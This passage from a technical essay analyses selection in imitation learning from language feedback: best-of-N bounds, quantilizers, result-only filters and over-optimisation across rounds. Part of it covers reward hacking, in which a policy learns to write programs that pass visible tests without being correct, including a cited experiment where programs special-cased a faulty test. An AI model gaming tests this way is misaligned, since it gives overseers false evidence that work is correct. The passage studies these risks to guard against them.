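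Small batches also can't be relied on to reproduce a low-temperature target. The error bound in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* grows rapidly as the temperature T falls. With five draws, the upper bound on the KL divergence from the tilted target to the sampled distribution is 0.24 at T = 0.5 and 7.0 at T = 0.1.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses best-of-N with an imperfect score. It bounds how far best-of-N can fall short of a good comparison policy, and the bound has two parts. The first part shrinks as N grows and depends on *coverage*, which is how well the source's outputs include those of the comparison policy. Coverage is measured by dividing the comparison policy's probability of each output by the source's, then averaging this ratio over the comparison policy's outputs. For the refiner in the four-summary example, the average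 is about 2 if the comparison policy writes only C and 100 if it writes only D, so competing with the second policy takes about 50 times as many draws.

The second part is √N times the score's typical error, so an error of 0.05 makes it 0.11 for five draws and 0.40 for 64. Huang and colleagues also found over-optimisation in practice. When they used a public reward model to choose answers to GSM8K problems, accuracy first rose with N and then fell.

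In some cases, exponential tilting cannot give the best possible guarantee at any temperature. An alternative is to give an output no weight if its score is below a cut-off, and a weight that rises linearly with the score above it. This prevents a rare output with a mistakenly high score from gaining the enormous weight that an exponential can give it.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge best-of-N more favorably by measuring win rates instead of average reward. They prove that, with a well-chosen N, it is as good as any method that samples and scores outputs, up to a logarithmic factor. But too large an N still does harm, so they propose drawing N outputs and picking at random from the top 1/M. The error from a mistaken score then grows with M instead of N, so extra draws are safe. With thirty refinements, ILF could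 pick at random from the top six, which would keep the multiplier at about five.

Their rule is in effect a *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed as a safer design for powerful AI agents. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes an agent that picks at random from the top fraction of a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. If the agent picks from the top 10%, its expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution, because no action becomes more than ten times as likely. The table shows the same effect, with worthless refinements making up 1% of all refinements but 5% of the top fifth.

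This guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If a wrong critique leads 90% of refinements to blame the landlord for the broken window, a random pick from the top fifth will do so too. *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 post by Ryan Carey, adds that quantilizing beats plain imitation only if some fairly common actions are much better than average. A good critique helps here by making good refinements common, so a lenient cut-off is enough.

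### Filters that check only the result

A filter that checks only the result can accept a right answer reached by bad reasoning, or a faulty program that passes its tests. Jiang and colleagues note that researchers use correct answers as a substitute for checking each reasoning step, which is often difficult or costly. This substitute is least reliable when guessing is easy. If a model reasons soundly on 40% of multiple-choice questions and guesses among five options on the rest, it gets 52% right, and 23% of the accepted explanations end in a lucky guess. Showing the model the answer, as STaR does after a failure, makes this problem worse.

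For programs, the risk of selecting a wrong one depends on both the tests and how often the refiner succeeds. The table combines the refiner's pass rates from the code study (2% before fine-tuning and 19% after) with hypothetical rates at which wrong programs pass, and assumes that every correct program passes.

| Refinements that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Accepted programs that are wrong |
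|---|---|---|
| 19% | 1% | 4% |
| 19% | 5% | 22% |
| 2% | 1% | 50% |

Tests that are adequate for easy tasks can be poor for hard ones, where correct programs are too rare to outnumber the incorrect programs that pass. This matters for ILF because it trains on tasks the policy has failed.

Sampling more refinements doesn't fix the problem. If the refiner can't solve a task and 1% of its wrong programs pass, thirty refinements have a 26% chance of adding a wrong program to the training data, and three hundred have a 95% chance. The filter also drops tasks with no passing program, so the usual limit on best-of-N, that it makes an output at most N times as likely, doesn't apply. If one refinement in a thousand passes, passing programs are a thousand times as common in that task's training data as among its refinements, whatever N is.

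Chen and colleagues also tested the final policy with only three unit tests per task, so their pass rates wouldn't show whether it had learned to write programs that pass the tests without being correct. A policy can learn to do this deliberately. In the reward-hacking experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, a filter that only ran the tests would have rejected the honest programs and accepted those with a special case for the faulty test. Hidden tests that cover unusual inputs would catch more programs that merely pass the tests the refiner sees.

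### Is one round with few refinements safe?

The best defence of ILF's selection step is that it is too weak to do much harm. The summarisation study chose among only five refinements and reported its main results after one round. Evaluators slightly preferred the selected refinements to random ones, so the score was probably helping. Even adding best-of-64 sampling with the trained reward model raised the final policy's win rate. These results show that the score was weak, but they show no sign of over-optimisation.

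Repeating the selection can remove the protection. If the policy learns each round's selected outputs perfectly, the next round draws from that policy, and the critiques have no effect, then three rounds of best-of-5 are equivalent to one round of best-of-125. The results below assume the same 1% of worthless refinements at the start.

| Rounds of best-of-5 | Worthless share | Average score | Average quality |
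|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 22% | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 72% | 1.00 | 0.28 |

Errors in the selection score would compound more slowly in real ILF if the refiner rewrote each first attempt thoroughly, because the refiner stays the same from round to round. But a refiner that makes small edits will keep most of the attempt, including a phrase that the judge scored too highly in the previous round.

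Fresh critiques are the main safeguard. A person who reads the new attempts can object to the phrase, and ILF's score then favours refinements that remove it. A fixed reward model would keep rewarding the phrase in every round.

That safeguard disappears if the critic misses the same errors as the judge. In the 2023 summarisation study, one instruction-tuned model wrote the first attempts, then wrote and scored the refinements, so the human critiques were the only independent check on the training data. Replacing the human annotators with that model would remove the check.
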